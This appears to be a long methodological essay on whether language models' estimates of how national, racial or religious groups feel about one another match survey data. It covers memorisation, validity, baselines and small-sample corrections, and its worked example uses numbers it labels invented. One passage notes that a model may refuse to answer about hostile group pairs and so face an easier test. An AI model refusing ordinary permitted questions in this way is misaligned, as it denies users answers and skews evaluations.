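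On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and widely cited US survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 345 respondents. On six other survey programmes, it was as accurate as a sample of between 13 and 79. For a question on which people split 60 to 40, a sample of 345 is typically off by about 2.6 percentage points, and a sample of 13 by about 13.6.

The result probably isn't explained by American questions being easier for the model. On 246 questions from a weekly US poll conducted after training, the same model was only as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. On the questions that the pollster asked again, reusing the result from a few weeks earlier was as accurate as a sample of 286. The model's accuracy on the General Social Survey is much closer to what copying old results would give.

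Memorisation can't account for everything the models got right, though. The sixteen models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents on 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after training had ended for all of them. Their ranking was also nearly the same as on the older surveys (rank correlation 0.98). If the older results had come mainly from memory, the ranking would probably have changed more.

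Asking a model whether it remembers a survey is much less informative, because a model that denies remembering it may still have learned something from it. Huang and Lee asked their three models for the published 2022 General Social Survey results, with instructions to answer only if they recalled the figures, and every run produced a denial. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports a similar test, in which three models declined all 180 requests to recall published figures. When the researchers removed the option to decline, two of the models gave answers that were more accurate than their ordinary estimates. The average error fell from 7.65 to 7.11 points for one model and from 8.84 to 7.27 for the other.

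Researchers can also test for recall by pairing a group's data with the wrong name. Powdthavee and Geiger gave their models data about each country, including how willing its people were to pay for climate action, and asked how willing those people thought others were. They then attached the wrong country names to the data. A model that recalled a stored figure for each name should have become much less accurate, but the errors changed by less than one percentage point. Reversing the data on people's own willingness raised the average error by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 3.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

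Those two models evidently used the data in the prompt. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most accurate model, the reversal added only 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so the test provides weaker evidence of how it reached its answers. The test also can't show what any model would do without the data, because a model with useful data in its prompt has little need to rely on memory. When the prompt contained only a country's name, Claude's average error was 7.6 points, and some of that accuracy could have come from memory.

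Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, ran a new survey, so GPT-4o couldn't have copied its answers. They asked 376 Americans whether they agreed with 64 statements, then had GPT-4o predict a person's view of one statement from that person's view of another. The correlations between statements implied by its predictions correlated at 0.77 with those in the real answers, and still at 0.72 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning. GPT-4o exaggerated the links, with many of its correlations close to −1 or +1.

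The best evidence about differences between rater groups comes from the weekly US poll that Bang and colleagues used. They had the models estimate results for twenty subgroups, defined by demographic characteristics, ideology, party or 2024 vote. Without the result for all adults in the prompt, the strongest model was as accurate as a poll of 27 members of a subgroup. Using the result for all adults as the estimate for every subgroup was as accurate as polling 15 members. When the prompt included that result, the model was as accurate as a poll of 163.

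The model must therefore have had information about how the subgroups differed from the public as a whole, but its training data couldn't have included these results. It may have learned the usual differences from older polls. The finding is an average that includes political subgroups, and the poll didn't focus on warmth toward social groups, so the accuracy could be much lower for Black Americans' feelings toward Asian Americans.

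### One target and 112 languages

General popularity can't explain the pattern in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, by Maxim Chupilkin, because Russia is the only target. In September 2026, Chupilkin asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine. In one pair, one statement was that Western sanctions on Russia are justified, and the other was that they are unjustified.

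Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 scores. The prompts didn't mention a nationality. Chupilkin calculated a balance for each language by subtracting the average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with pro-Russian ones. For example, an average agreement of 20 out of 100 with the pro-Russian statements and 70 with the pro-Ukrainian ones gives a balance of −50.

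The balance was negative, favouring Ukraine, in every language, but much more strongly in some than in others: −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin Chinese and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared it with the share of people who viewed Russia favourably in a 2024 Pew survey. The correlation across the survey's 35 countries was 0.569. It stayed between 0.546 and 0.591 when any one pair of statements was dropped, and it was positive for each of the three models separately.

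Chupilkin reports a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.62, calculated by repeatedly resampling the pairs of statements and the models' answers while keeping the same 35 countries. The interval therefore shows how much the result might change with other statements on the same subject, not with other countries. Treating the countries as a random sample and using Fisher's method gives a much wider interval, from about 0.29 to 0.76. It still excludes zero, but a true correlation of 0.3 would mean the balance accounts for only 9% of the variation in opinion.

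Even that interval is too narrow if the countries aren't independent. Countries with the same official languages get the same balance, so if English is the only official language in five countries, the same score is counted five times. But identical scores can't reflect any differences in opinion among those countries, which tends to lower the correlation.

Chupilkin averaged countries with identical sets of languages into one observation. The correlation rose to 0.644, so repeated scores didn't create the relationship, though they do reduce the amount of independent evidence. If averaging left 25 observations, the 95% interval around 0.644 would run from about 0.33 to 0.83. The correlation also stayed positive without the countries that use English, French or Spanish. Neither check accounts for neighbouring countries that have different languages but similar histories, such as Latvia, Lithuania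 and Estonia, which were all among the most pro-Ukrainian in the results.

The models probably did not rely on memorised polls here, because they rated statements about the war and never estimated Russia's popularity. It is harder to rule out that they relied on known alliances, because the balance correlated at −0.707 with aid to Ukraine, as mentioned earlier, and at 0.384 with how far 183 countries had withheld support for Ukraine in United Nations votes.

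The correlation with aid is further from zero than the correlation with opinion, but this is only weak evidence that the models follow governments more closely than publics. The two figures come from different sets of countries. Also, if countries are treated as a sample, the interval for aid runs from about −0.83 to −0.51, which overlaps heavily with the interval for opinion when the sign is ignored. A better test would compare countries whose governments have similar positions and check whether the balance still follows public opinion.

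Poor language comprehension might also contribute. The countries at the Russia-leaning end of the ranking include the Central African Republic, Mali, the Maldives and Laos, whose languages probably make up very little of the training text. A model that only partly understands a statement may rate it near the middle of the scale. If it does this for both sides, the balance is close to zero, which looks Russia-leaning because every well-understood language has a strongly negative balance. Chupilkin relied on automatic translation and checks, which may also work less well in these languages. Having the models rate simple true and false statements in all 112 languages would show whether their ratings of the two are closer together where the balance is near zero.

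### Feelings inferred from conflicts

A model could also infer feelings from facts about conflicts and alliances. If two countries are at war, their people probably dislike each other. But this inference assumes that feelings are mutual, and often they aren't. In Pew's 2022 survey, for example, Mormons viewed evangelicals warmly, but evangelicals viewed Mormons unfavourably on balance. A model whose scores were based only on how well the two groups got along would give the same score to each group's view of the other.

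Researchers can test whether the correlation comes only from knowledge of the relationship between two groups, A and B. They subtract the model's score for B's view of A from its score for A's view of B, and do the same with the survey figures. This cancels out anything the two directions share, such as a history of conflict. If the model's differences are unrelated to the survey's, the original correlation may have come entirely from knowledge of the relationship. A match would be better evidence, but not proof, of pair-specific knowledge, because the differences still reflect how warmly each group views others in general and how popular each group is.

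### Western views of everyone

English-language text contains many opinions about Thai people and about Russians, but probably far fewer opinions expressed by Thai people about Russians. A model that lacks information about Thai opinion might fall back on what Americans or Europeans think of Russia. The correlation would still be positive if Thai and Western opinions happened to be similar.

Asking the question in another language can reveal some dependence on English, but it doesn't isolate the cause. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* examined how models from different regions rate political figures and found that the regional divide largely matched the language divide. A developer's location affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its rules about acceptable answers, so an outsider can't easily separate these influences.

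Accuracy is lower outside the West, as this explanation predicts. Bang and colleagues found that even the best model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents on Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and a collection of global surveys. But random errors from a model with little information about these countries would also lower accuracy. Errors in the direction of Western opinion would be more specific evidence. To look for them, researchers could compare the model's scores for the targets with each non-Western rater group's ratings and with American ratings of the same targets.

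Chupilkin's results suggest a shared view with small local variations. The models' combined answers favoured the Ukrainian side in every language, with an average balance across countries of −47.9 and a standard deviation of only 4.7. The correlation reflects only these small differences between languages. The shared view may come from models rating the pro-Ukrainian statements as better supported by the facts, rather than from a Western prejudice.

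*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models' output with Pew's 2013 survey of moral attitudes in 39 countries. The models completed sentences about whether people in a given country consider something, such as divorce or drinking alcohol, morally right or wrong. The correlation with the survey was 0.573 for a version of Google's Gemma and −0.602 for Llama 2 70B. These correlations combine all the countries and topics, so a model could do well by learning which behaviour most people condemn, with no information about how countries differ. Correlating the countries separately for each topic would remove this problem. The same problem arises with social groups if a model has learned only which groups are popular with everyone.

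### How often a group is mentioned

Agreement can even come from something unrelated to attitudes. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained word vectors on Twitter posts from 214 US metropolitan areas. They started with one set of vectors for the whole country and continued training it separately for each area on 500,000 of that area's tweets. They then measured how much more closely names typical of White Americans were associated with pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans were.

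This measure of bias correlated with five indicators of racial attitudes or inequality in the same areas. The relationships remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population and region. They were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White names:

| Indicator | Correlation with word-vector bias | After controlling for name frequency |
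|---|---|---|
| Implicit preference for White people | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Stated preference for White people | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

People use positive words more often than negative ones, and training word vectors tends to place common words near other common words. Rare names therefore end up closer to negative words, regardless of what people write about those who have them. Black names are rarer where fewer Black Americans live, so those areas appeared more biased. The share of Black residents is also related to many of the indicators, which produced the correlations.

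Three of the five correlations were also in the wrong direction, which alone should have raised doubts. For example, areas with more racial resentment had less word-vector bias. The paper's conclusion that name frequency explains all five relationships is slightly stronger than the figures justify. The coefficient for segregation fell only from −0.19 to −0.12, and 214 areas may be too few to detect a weak remaining relationship.

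Chatbots don't score groups by measuring distances between word vectors, so the same quirk may not affect their replies. Frequency could still matter, because a model might give bland, polite replies about groups that rarely appear in its training data and mention more disputes when discussing groups that are often in the news. For group pairs, researchers should count how often the two names occur together and how often each occurs alone. They can do this in an open collection of web text, then check whether the correlation with the survey remains after controlling for the counts.

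### Measuring the tone of public text

To show that a model absorbed attitudes from ordinary text, researchers also need to know what attitudes that text contains. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* makes this possible for some groups. It contains more than 527 million English-language Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 that mention groups defined by race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight or skin tone. Keyword searches also find irrelevant posts, such as posts about black chess pieces, so its creators used trained classifiers and further rules to remove them. In a final check of 700 comments, two human raters agreed that about 94% were relevant.

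Software can measure the tone of the corpus directly, but the result depends heavily on which program is used. Stanza labelled 64% of a sample of posts negative, VADER 35% and TextBlob 20%. Averaging the three gives a moderately reliable score, on which posts about Black people were more negative (−0.21 in standardised units) than posts about White people (−0.04).

Pew's 2019 survey did not show such a difference, since White and Black Americans received the same average rating from the other groups. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the population, and posts about Black people may be negative because they discuss racism, so the disagreement doesn't show that either measurement is wrong. It does help separate two explanations, because a model whose tone is clearly colder about Black than White Americans resembles the text more than the survey.

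ISAAC's creators also compared the tone of posts about sexuality with Gallup's annual figures for support for same-sex marriage. Over 17 years, the correlation was 0.71. Support rose from 40% in 2008 to 71% in 2023, and the tone was most negative in 2008 and most positive in 2023. But year-to-year changes in tone and support had a correlation of −0.08, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.43. Support also began rising in 2009, long before the largest improvements in tone, which came between 2018 and 2023. A model trained on such text could therefore reflect the long-term direction of public opinion but lag behind it by years.

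The corpus has limits for studying group pairs. It doesn't cover nationality or religion, and it records what a post is about but not the race or religion of its author. It includes estimated home states for about 5% of users, so researchers could compare how people in different states write about a target group. They can't use the posts to repeat the experiment on Llama 2, because the terms of use prohibit training generative AI on them. But the software for building the corpus is public and works with other sources of text.

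### Does a model that has read the polls track opinion?

Even if a test finds that most of a model's agreement with surveys comes from published results in its training data, the model can reasonably be said to track opinion. If Asian Americans had felt colder toward Black Americans in 2019, Pew would have published a lower figure, the training text would have contained that figure, and the model would have given a different answer. The answer depends on opinion indirectly, as a newspaper's report of a poll does. A political scientist can likewise know what the public thinks from reading polls. For a user who wants to know how Asian Americans felt in 2019, a memorised figure may be the best answer available.

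The argument against counting memorized poll results as tracking public opinion is that the model tracks the poll, and tracks opinion only as well as the poll did. If Pew had accidentally printed 26 instead of 62, the model would have learned 26. A researcher who compared the model with the published table would find perfect agreement, although both figures were wrong. Agreement with a survey is evidence about a model's accuracy only if the model's figure could have differed from the survey's, and a copied figure could not. The model's figure also stays the same after opinion changes, until someone runs another poll and developers train the model on it. By this argument, the model provides no information about opinion beyond what Pew has already published.

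A model can use polls to estimate something they didn't measure, a possibility both sides overlook when they assume that it either copies a poll or does without one. Bang and colleagues tested this by giving models real results from the weekly US poll and asking about other questions in the same poll. Without any results, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. The equivalent sample size rose to 38.5 with results from three other questions, and to 50.5 with results from half of the poll's questions. The model couldn't have copied these answers, since the prompt didn't contain them and the poll took place after training.

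It is therefore more useful to test whether a model can estimate opinions beyond the polls in its training data than whether that data includes polls. If a model uses Pew's figures on how Black and White Americans rate Asian Americans to estimate correctly how they rate a group that Pew left out, it can reasonably be said to track opinion. That description is misleading for a model that is accurate only on published results, even if every figure it repeats is correct.

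## How to design a test that could fail

A model that only repeats published polls may match Pew's 2019 averages as well as a model that can estimate opinion on a pair no pollster has covered. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a test that the first model would fail. Psychologists had a similar problem in the 1950s, when they had many questionnaires that correlated with something but no settled way to decide what they measured.

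### Criterion, convergent and discriminant validity

*Validity* is the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The simplest check is to correlate the test's scores with an outside measurement that people already trust, which gives evidence of *criterion validity*. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call this check predictive if the outside measurement comes later and concurrent if it comes at about the same time. Comparing a model's scores with survey results checks criterion validity.

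Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But a researcher who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to answer the objection that it might measure academic ambition, and other correlations can help. If scores also rise with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and are unrelated to career aims, anxiety is the better explanation. The correlations that Tanaka and colleagues found are open to the same kind of objection.

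A criterion can also be a poor measure of what you want to test. Cronbach and Meehl describe researchers who validated a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. If the two groups had scored the same, the researchers would have had reason to doubt the scale. A perfect match between scores and attendance would have been suspicious too, because some people attend without enthusiasm. Similarly, a score for how warmly Koreans feel toward Japanese people should be somewhat related to how many Koreans holiday in Japan, but air fares also affect that number.

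Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added a requirement that is easy to overlook. Two different methods of measuring the same attitude should agree, which is *convergent validity*. They should also agree better than measures of different attitudes do, which is *discriminant validity*. One of their examples concerns attitudes toward fathers, bosses and peers, which researchers measured by interview and by a checklist of descriptive traits. These are the correlations between the two methods:

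| | Father, checklist | Boss, checklist | Peers, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father, interview | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Boss, interview | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| Peers, interview | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.23 |

The measures of attitude toward fathers meet both requirements, at least weakly, since 0.40 is the highest value in its row and column. The measures of attitude toward bosses meet neither. Yet in the interviews, attitudes toward fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, and a researcher who had only the interviews might have concluded that people have a general attitude toward authority. Attitudes toward fathers and peers correlated at 0.65 in the same interviews, though peers have no authority. Much of the correlation evidently came from the interview method.

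The same check works for pairs of groups, where one group rates another, if we compare the groups giving the ratings. Across 15 nationalities of raters, a model's scores for feelings toward Russians should correlate more strongly with the survey's ratings of Russians than with its ratings of Japanese people. If the two correlations are 0.60 and 0.55, the model has mostly picked up which nationalities rate everyone warmly.

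Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to language models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, giving 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores related to one another much as they do in people, so the questionnaires passed the convergent check. The researchers then compared the racism scores with the models' housing advice, measuring whether a model recommended better-off neighbourhoods to White users than to Black users. For both racism and sexism, models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave in a more biased way.

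An adapted implicit association test has done better. Its results correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the models generated, according to a finding cited in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025). But both comparisons show only whether one kind of model output predicts another. Survey data are still needed to check whether either kind of output agrees with public opinion.

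### Settling the claim and the survey

A test needs a claim that some possible result would contradict. "The model tracks public opinion" is too loose, because five meanings of sentiment and five standards of tracking make 25 combinations, and at least one will nearly always appear to support it. A usable claim specifies one combination. For example, a researcher might claim that a particular version of a model, when asked how one nationality feels about another, gives thermometer readings that rank the pairs more accurately than the targets' general popularity does. This claim is only about the order of the readings the model reports, so neither the model's tone nor the level of its readings could contradict it.

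The researcher should choose a survey that fits the claim, name its question, answer scale, population and interview dates, and then ask the model about exactly those things. The researcher has to choose between favourable shares and average ratings before seeing the results, since the two can rank groups differently. In a survey of several countries, the pollster should use the same interviewing method everywhere, so that differences in candour aren't mistaken for differences in warmth.

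### Choosing groups by a rule

Researchers who pick groups by hand can raise the correlation without meaning to. Adding one or two widely disliked countries widens the range of ratings, and famous rivalries are the pairs most likely to appear in a model's training data. A written selection rule prevents this. For example, researchers could take the 15 most populous countries where a pollster can safely interview a nationwide sample, with no more than three from any region. The regional limit reduces the problem of neighbours that share a history.

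Fifteen nationalities rating one another give 15 × 14 = 210 pairs, counting both directions. Comparing the two directions helps show whether a model has learned only which nationalities are in conflict.

Choosing pairs by a rule also brings in pairs about which people have no special feelings, which a test needs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison based on 156 psychology and management experiments. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A test limited to well-known effects would have found only the first result. Similarly, a test limited to well-known hostilities can't reveal that a model produces hostility between groups that are indifferent to each other.

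### Asking, scoring and counting refusals

Each question needs several wordings, because one wording can favour a model by luck. Jung and colleagues rephrased every questionnaire item and had 150 Americans answer both versions, so they knew how much rewording changes people's answers before they judged the models. The models' answers were fairly consistent across rewordings, but much less so when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people. A group-pair test should therefore vary the order too, and ask in both English and the rater group's main language. With six wordings, two languages and ten repetitions, 210 pairs produce 25,200 replies (somewhat fewer if a rater group's main language is English). Comparing the scores from two halves of the wordings then measures their reliability.

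If the claim is about thermometer readings, the model can give the number itself, without sentiment software. A claim about free text needs at least two scorers that work differently. The researcher should set the required level of agreement with human readers in advance, then check each scorer against them on a few hundred replies. A language model used as a scorer shouldn't score replies from its own developer's models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) followed this rule. Gemini, for example, did not rate the responses of other Google models.

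A model that refuses to discuss 60 hostile pairs and does well on the other 150 has had an easier test than one that answered them all. The researcher should therefore publish the refusal rates and judge the baselines only on the pairs that the model answered. It also makes sense to set a limit in advance, such as failing any model that refuses more than a tenth of the pairs, since a user can't rely on a model that doesn't answer on the pairs of most interest.

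### Baselines

These simple predictions cost almost nothing to make, and each one tests a rival explanation:

| Baseline | Prediction for A toward B | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Target effect only | B's average rating from other groups in the last survey | It has some information about who is doing the rating |
| Last survey's value | A's rating of B the last time a pollster asked | It has information about how opinion has changed |
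| List of known conflicts | Cold if A and B are in a serious dispute, warm otherwise | It has more than a newspaper reader's knowledge of who is at odds |

Whoever writes the list of conflicts should not see the survey or the model's scores beforehand. If no earlier survey covered a pair, there is no last value to copy, so the target effect is usually the strongest of the three.

A simple baseline can be more accurate than a sophisticated method. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), models simulated Americans' answers about whether they live better than their parents did. The simulated averages were wrong by 34 to 50%, depending on the method. The average of random answers was wrong by only 2.3%, because the true average happened to be near the middle of the scale. Without that comparison, a reader might have assumed that even a poor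 simulation was more accurate than random answers.

### A fresh survey and a fixed pass mark

The survey should take place after the model's training data ends, and the researcher should turn off the model's internet access. The researcher can also deposit the model's answers publicly before the pollster releases any results, so that nobody can adjust the prompts to fit them. The pollster could hold back the averages for some of the pairs for a year or two, because once all 210 are online, they are useless for testing the next generation of models.

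To measure uncertainty, the researcher draws 15 nationalities at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the pairs between different nationalities in the draw. Repeating this thousands of times and recalculating the model's advantage over the baseline each time gives an interval. The researcher resamples nationalities because treating the 210 pairs as independent would overstate the amount of data. To test whether the match with public opinion could be a coincidence, the researcher shuffles the labels of whole groups.

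Researchers should set the pass mark before comparing the model's sentiment scores with public opinion data. They should define it relative to the baseline, because a fixed threshold such as "a correlation above 0.6" may be easy to reach for one set of countries and impossible for another. It should also be specific enough that people who disagree about the model would agree on whether it passed.

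### A worked example with 15 nationalities

Suppose researchers follow this plan and let the model pass in either of two ways. It passes if it has a higher correlation with the new survey than the target-effect baseline does, and the whole 95% interval for the difference is above zero. It also passes if adding its scores to the baseline reduces the baseline's typical error by at least half a point, which gives credit to a model that predicts popularity poorly but particular pairs well. These numbers are invented.

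The model's readings correlate with the survey at 0.74, higher than any of the 45 correlations in the 2024 test. Treating the 210 pairs as independent gives an interval of 0.67 to 0.80. Many researchers would report this as a success without testing further.

The baseline's correlation is 0.78. It uses nothing except each nationality's average rating in the last survey, so it predicts the same warmth toward Italians from everyone. The difference of −0.04 has an interval from −0.12 to +0.05, and the model fails the first condition. Splitting both sets of ratings with the social relations model shows why:

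| Part of the rating | Standard deviation in the survey | Standard deviation in the model | Correlation between them | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target effect | 8.0 | 9.0 | 0.95 | 68.4 |
| Rater effect | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Pair-specific part | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Whole rating | 10.0 | 9.7 | 0.74 | 71.9 |

The overall correlation is the total of the products, 71.9, divided by 10.0 × 9.7. (This assumes that a nationality's popularity is unrelated to how warmly it rates others.) The target effect accounts for 68.4 of the 71.9, or 95%. The model predicts very well which nationalities are popular, but very poorly who likes whom. If we compare only the raters of one target at a time, the average correlation falls to about 0.16.

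For example, nationality K might have an average rating of 68, while its neighbour L rates it at 53 because of an old grievance. The baseline predicts that L will rate K at 68, and the model predicts 66. These predictions are 15 and 13 points too high, so someone who consulted the model would learn almost nothing about L's view of K in particular.

The model also fails the second condition. The baseline's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 6.3 points, and adding the model's information about raters and pairs, with the best possible weights, lowers it only to 6.2. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the test was large enough to detect a modest ability. After fitting the mean and the two sets of effects, 181 of the 210 values are still free to vary. If these are roughly independent, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting a true pair-specific correlation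 of 0.21.

Another model could fail the first condition even though it should pass. Suppose its pair-specific scores correlate at 0.50 with the survey's, but its estimates of popularity are so poor that its overall correlation is only 0.60. Adding its pair-specific scores to the baseline would reduce the typical error from 6.3 to 5.8 points, which just meets the half-point mark.

### What to do with a model that partly passes

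The failing model in the example could still be useful to someone who only wants to know which nationalities are popular. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, by D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, proposes judging a model by its intended use. Their framework separates *predictive* validity (getting individual people's answers right), *distributional* validity (getting the average, spread and shape of the answers right) and *substantive* validity (preserving the relationships that the user wants to study). It has no overall score, because success on one of these can't make up for failure on another that the user needs.

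They tried it with four models and up to 12,583 Europeans' answers about artificial intelligence. For general attitudes and expected effects at work, all the models put age and education groups in nearly the right order, with correlations of at least 0.96, although there were few groups to order. But Grok 4.1 Fast made the differences between education groups more than three times too large on general attitudes. Correlations across the 27 countries' averages were much lower, from 0.19 to 0.73 depending on the model and subject. A researcher could have used some of these samples to find out which education groups are keener on the technology, but would have needed separate evidence to compare countries. Comparing rater nationalities also requires separate evidence, because it is a comparison between countries.

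Tigre and Souto turn this kind of judgement into a decision about whether to trust the model, correct it or abandon it for each part of the population. Trusting it requires evidence from real people on the question being studied, and the decision applies only to that family of questions, model version, prompt, population and time. Whether correction is possible depends partly on the type of error. If a simulated Thai sample contains too many young people, giving them less weight can help. If the simulated young Thais are warmer toward Russians than real young Thais are, reweighting by age won't fix the error, and the researcher needs real answers.

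Researchers shouldn't turn a partial pass into a full one by changing their claim. If their model fails on pairs but succeeds on popularity, they can report that and test the narrower claim on the next survey. But if they looked at 25 combinations before choosing that claim, the first survey is poor evidence for it.

### Using past errors to widen the interval

A failed test also shows how wrong the model tends to be, and that information has a use. Tan and Zrnic, in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, use errors on past questions to put an honest interval around a simulated answer to a new one. A simple version of their method, with invented numbers, goes like this:

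1. Find past questions with real survey results, such as average ratings for 19 group pairs.
2. Have the model simulate respondents for each pair, and subtract the simulated average from the real one.
3. Put the 19 gaps in order. Suppose they run from −14 to +4.
4. Simulate respondents for the new pair. Suppose their average is 60.
5. Add the lowest and highest gaps to 60, which gives an interval from 46 to 64.

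This is a 90% interval if the new pair is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that nothing about it makes its gap likely to be larger or smaller than theirs. Its gap is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest. Otherwise, the interval contains the rating a real survey would have found. The interval isn't centred on 60 because the model has usually been too warm. The full method widens the interval to allow for sampling error in the surveys and the simulations.

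Tan and Zrnic tested the method on simulated thermometer ratings that other researchers had collected from ChatGPT. Eleven target groups and three kinds of respondent (Democrats, Republicans and independents) gave 33 averages in each election year. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real contained the true 2020 average in only 3% of cases. After Tan and Zrnic adjusted the intervals using the 33 gaps between simulated and real averages in 2016, they contained the true average in 97% of cases, above the guaranteed 85%.

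The adjustment makes the intervals wide. The median adjusted interval was 29.8 points wide, while all 12 of Pew's averages for race in 2019 fell within 11 points of one another. An interval that wide reflects the uncertainty accurately but can't show which group another group prefers. In a second test, on presidential approval by region, the intervals were about 44 points wide for the president's own party and 20 for the other party. All 48 pairs of adjusted intervals contained the survey's figures, compared with none of the unadjusted ones. A harder thermometer test would compare the adjusted intervals with ones made by carrying the real 2016 ratings forward four years and adding a margin for change. Those intervals may well have been narrower, without using any model.

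Exchangeability is a demanding assumption for group pairs. Pollsters tend to ask about large and prominent groups, so a pair that nobody has surveyed is probably less familiar to the model too, and its gap could be larger than any past gap. Tan and Zrnic offer a version that gives more weight to similar past questions, but its guarantee weakens as the new question becomes less like them. Even the original guarantee holds only on average across questions, not for any particular one. The method also needs many past pairs. With 11 of Pew's race pairs as the past and the twelfth as the new question, the simple version can reach a level of at most 83%, because the new gap has a 2 in 12 chance of lying outside the range of the other 11.

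### Correcting with a small human sample

If the researcher can interview even 100 members of the rater group, there is a more direct remedy. The model predicts answers for a large number of people whose characteristics are known, and also for the 100 who gave real answers. The estimate that Krsteski and colleagues tested is:

corrected average = λ × average prediction for the large group + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) for the people interviewed

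The number λ ranges from 0, where the model's predictions are not used, to 1, where they are used in full. Suppose the model predicts an average of 66 for the large group and 65 for the 100 people interviewed, whose real average is 58. The corrected average is 66 + (58 − 65) = 59 when λ is 1, and 58 when λ is 0. The researchers used the data to set λ to the value that gave the most precise result.

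They tried this on three survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, with four ways of simulating respondents. The simulations alone were wrong by 35 to 86% on average, depending on the method. With 100 human answers and a well-chosen λ, the average error fell to about 3 to 5%. When λ was forced to 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 human answers alone. They also found that when the number of human answers is fixed, most should be used for the correction rather than for training the model further.

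Most of the improvement came from the people interviewed. The best combination made the 100 interviews as informative as 114, and each method's average gain was between 1 and 7%. A model can save many interviews only if it predicts individuals' answers accurately, which current models usually don't do.

Unlike task exchangeability, this correction doesn't assume that the new question resembles old ones, but it does need real answers from the group whose opinion is being estimated. A correction for the whole population may not improve estimates for every group within it. In one case that Tigre and Souto cite from this study, it increased the error for women by 58.5% while reducing the error for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7%. To correct an estimate of how Asian Americans feel about Black Americans, a researcher should therefore interview Asian Americans. Interviews can also mislead if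 people's willingness to respond depends on the answer they would give, which could happen if people who dislike a group avoid surveys about it. In simulations of this problem, Tigre and Souto found that supposed 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

A researcher with both past surveys and a few interviews can calculate a 97.5% interval from each and keep only the overlap. Their two chances of error add up to 5%, so the overlap is a 95% interval.

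### Whether the test costs too much

This design is hard to justify if the model will be used only once. People use models because surveys are expensive, but the design begins by commissioning surveys in 15 countries, which would already provide the answers. If a charity wants to know how Thais feel about Cambodians, it should interview a few hundred Thais, and the model would save it perhaps a dozen interviews.

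It has less force when many people will use the same model. The survey can also be smaller than it sounds. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 300 equally weighted interviews has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is small compared with the 5-point standard deviation of the pair-specific part in the example. Covering all 210 pairs would then take 4,500 interviews, with fewer new ones if the questions can be added to an existing international survey. Each new version of the model needs another test, but the pairs that the pollster held back can be used for that as long as they stay unpublished and opinion hasn't changed much.

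Skipping the test saves money, but decisions based on wrong answers can still harm people. Hullman and colleagues argue that, even under favourable conditions, agreement between a model and people in one setting can't rule out systematic error in another. They see more promise in running the simulation first and using its results to suggest what to study in people. For group attitudes, a researcher with little money could use a model to try out confusing questions or pick the 20 pairs where its readings differ most from the baseline, then spend the whole budget on interviews about those.
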